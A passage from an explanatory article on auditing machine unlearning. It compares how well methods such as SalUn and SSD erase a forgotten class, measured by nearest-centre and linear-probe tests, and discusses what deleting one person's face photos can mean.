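| POUR-P | – | 0.627 | 83.4% |

The two studies trained separate networks, so the rows match only approximately. Even so, RUV accepts SSD almost as often as retraining, but the probe recognises the forgotten class far more often after SSD than after retraining. Similarity to the retrained networks does not show that the information is gone either. POUR-P is closer to them than SCRUB is, yet the probe recovers much more from POUR-P.

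RUV also accepted SalUn's class deletions on CIFAR-10 in 99.0 per cent of audits, but Habbati and colleagues could still recognise 93.2 per cent of the forgotten images from the centre of five examples, compared with 41.5 per cent after retraining. SalUn had probably moved the images' representations as a group, so they were still close together.

Habbati and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the arrangement of the hidden states from the information in them. They compared SalUn with a version that could change only the early layers. Both versions stopped naming the forgotten class. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

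| Network | Nearest centre | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 25.4% | 87.4% |
| SalUn | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Early layers only | 59.0% | 92.2% |

On the nearest-centre measure, SalUn looks exactly like retraining, while the other version looks like a failure. A linear probe detects the class equally well in both, about five points more often than in the retrained network. Changing the late layers rearranged the hidden states but made the class no harder to separate. Habbati and colleagues warn that audits based on such geometric scores "can be satisfied by updates that erase nothing". The warning also applies to the input-set test, which relies on distance. However, five points is a modest excess, and the probe would detect most of what it does on CIFAR-100 even if the network had never seen the forgotten images.

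### What deletion can mean for a face

Face recognition systems learn general features that let them distinguish people they never trained on, which is why new users can register. If a company deletes one woman's photos and retrains from scratch, the new network will probably still place her photos near one another and away from other people's. An audit that treated this grouping as evidence that the network retained her data would fail every useful face recognition system, including those that had never trained on her photos.

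A person who makes such a request is asking for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which removes only the extra knowledge that came from her photos. The model may still tell her apart from other people. An auditor could estimate this extra knowledge by comparing her training photos with other photos of her that the company had set aside at random before training. A network retrained without her training photos should show no systematic difference between the two groups. If the audited network places the training photos closer together or recognises them more reliably, it has retained information specific to them. This comparison doesn't require a retrained network, but few companies will have set any photos aside.

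Facts that nobody could infer from a person's face, such as their name, address or diagnosis, are easier to audit. They can serve as the target attribute of an input-set test, as the randomly assigned birthplaces did for the eight authors.

Pretraining complicates both cases. *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests that if the records were used only in a later stage of training, the company can repeat that stage without them, starting from the same pretrained model. But if the pretraining data also included her photos, the resulting reference model was trained on them too, and an unlearned model could match it perfectly while still retaining information from them.
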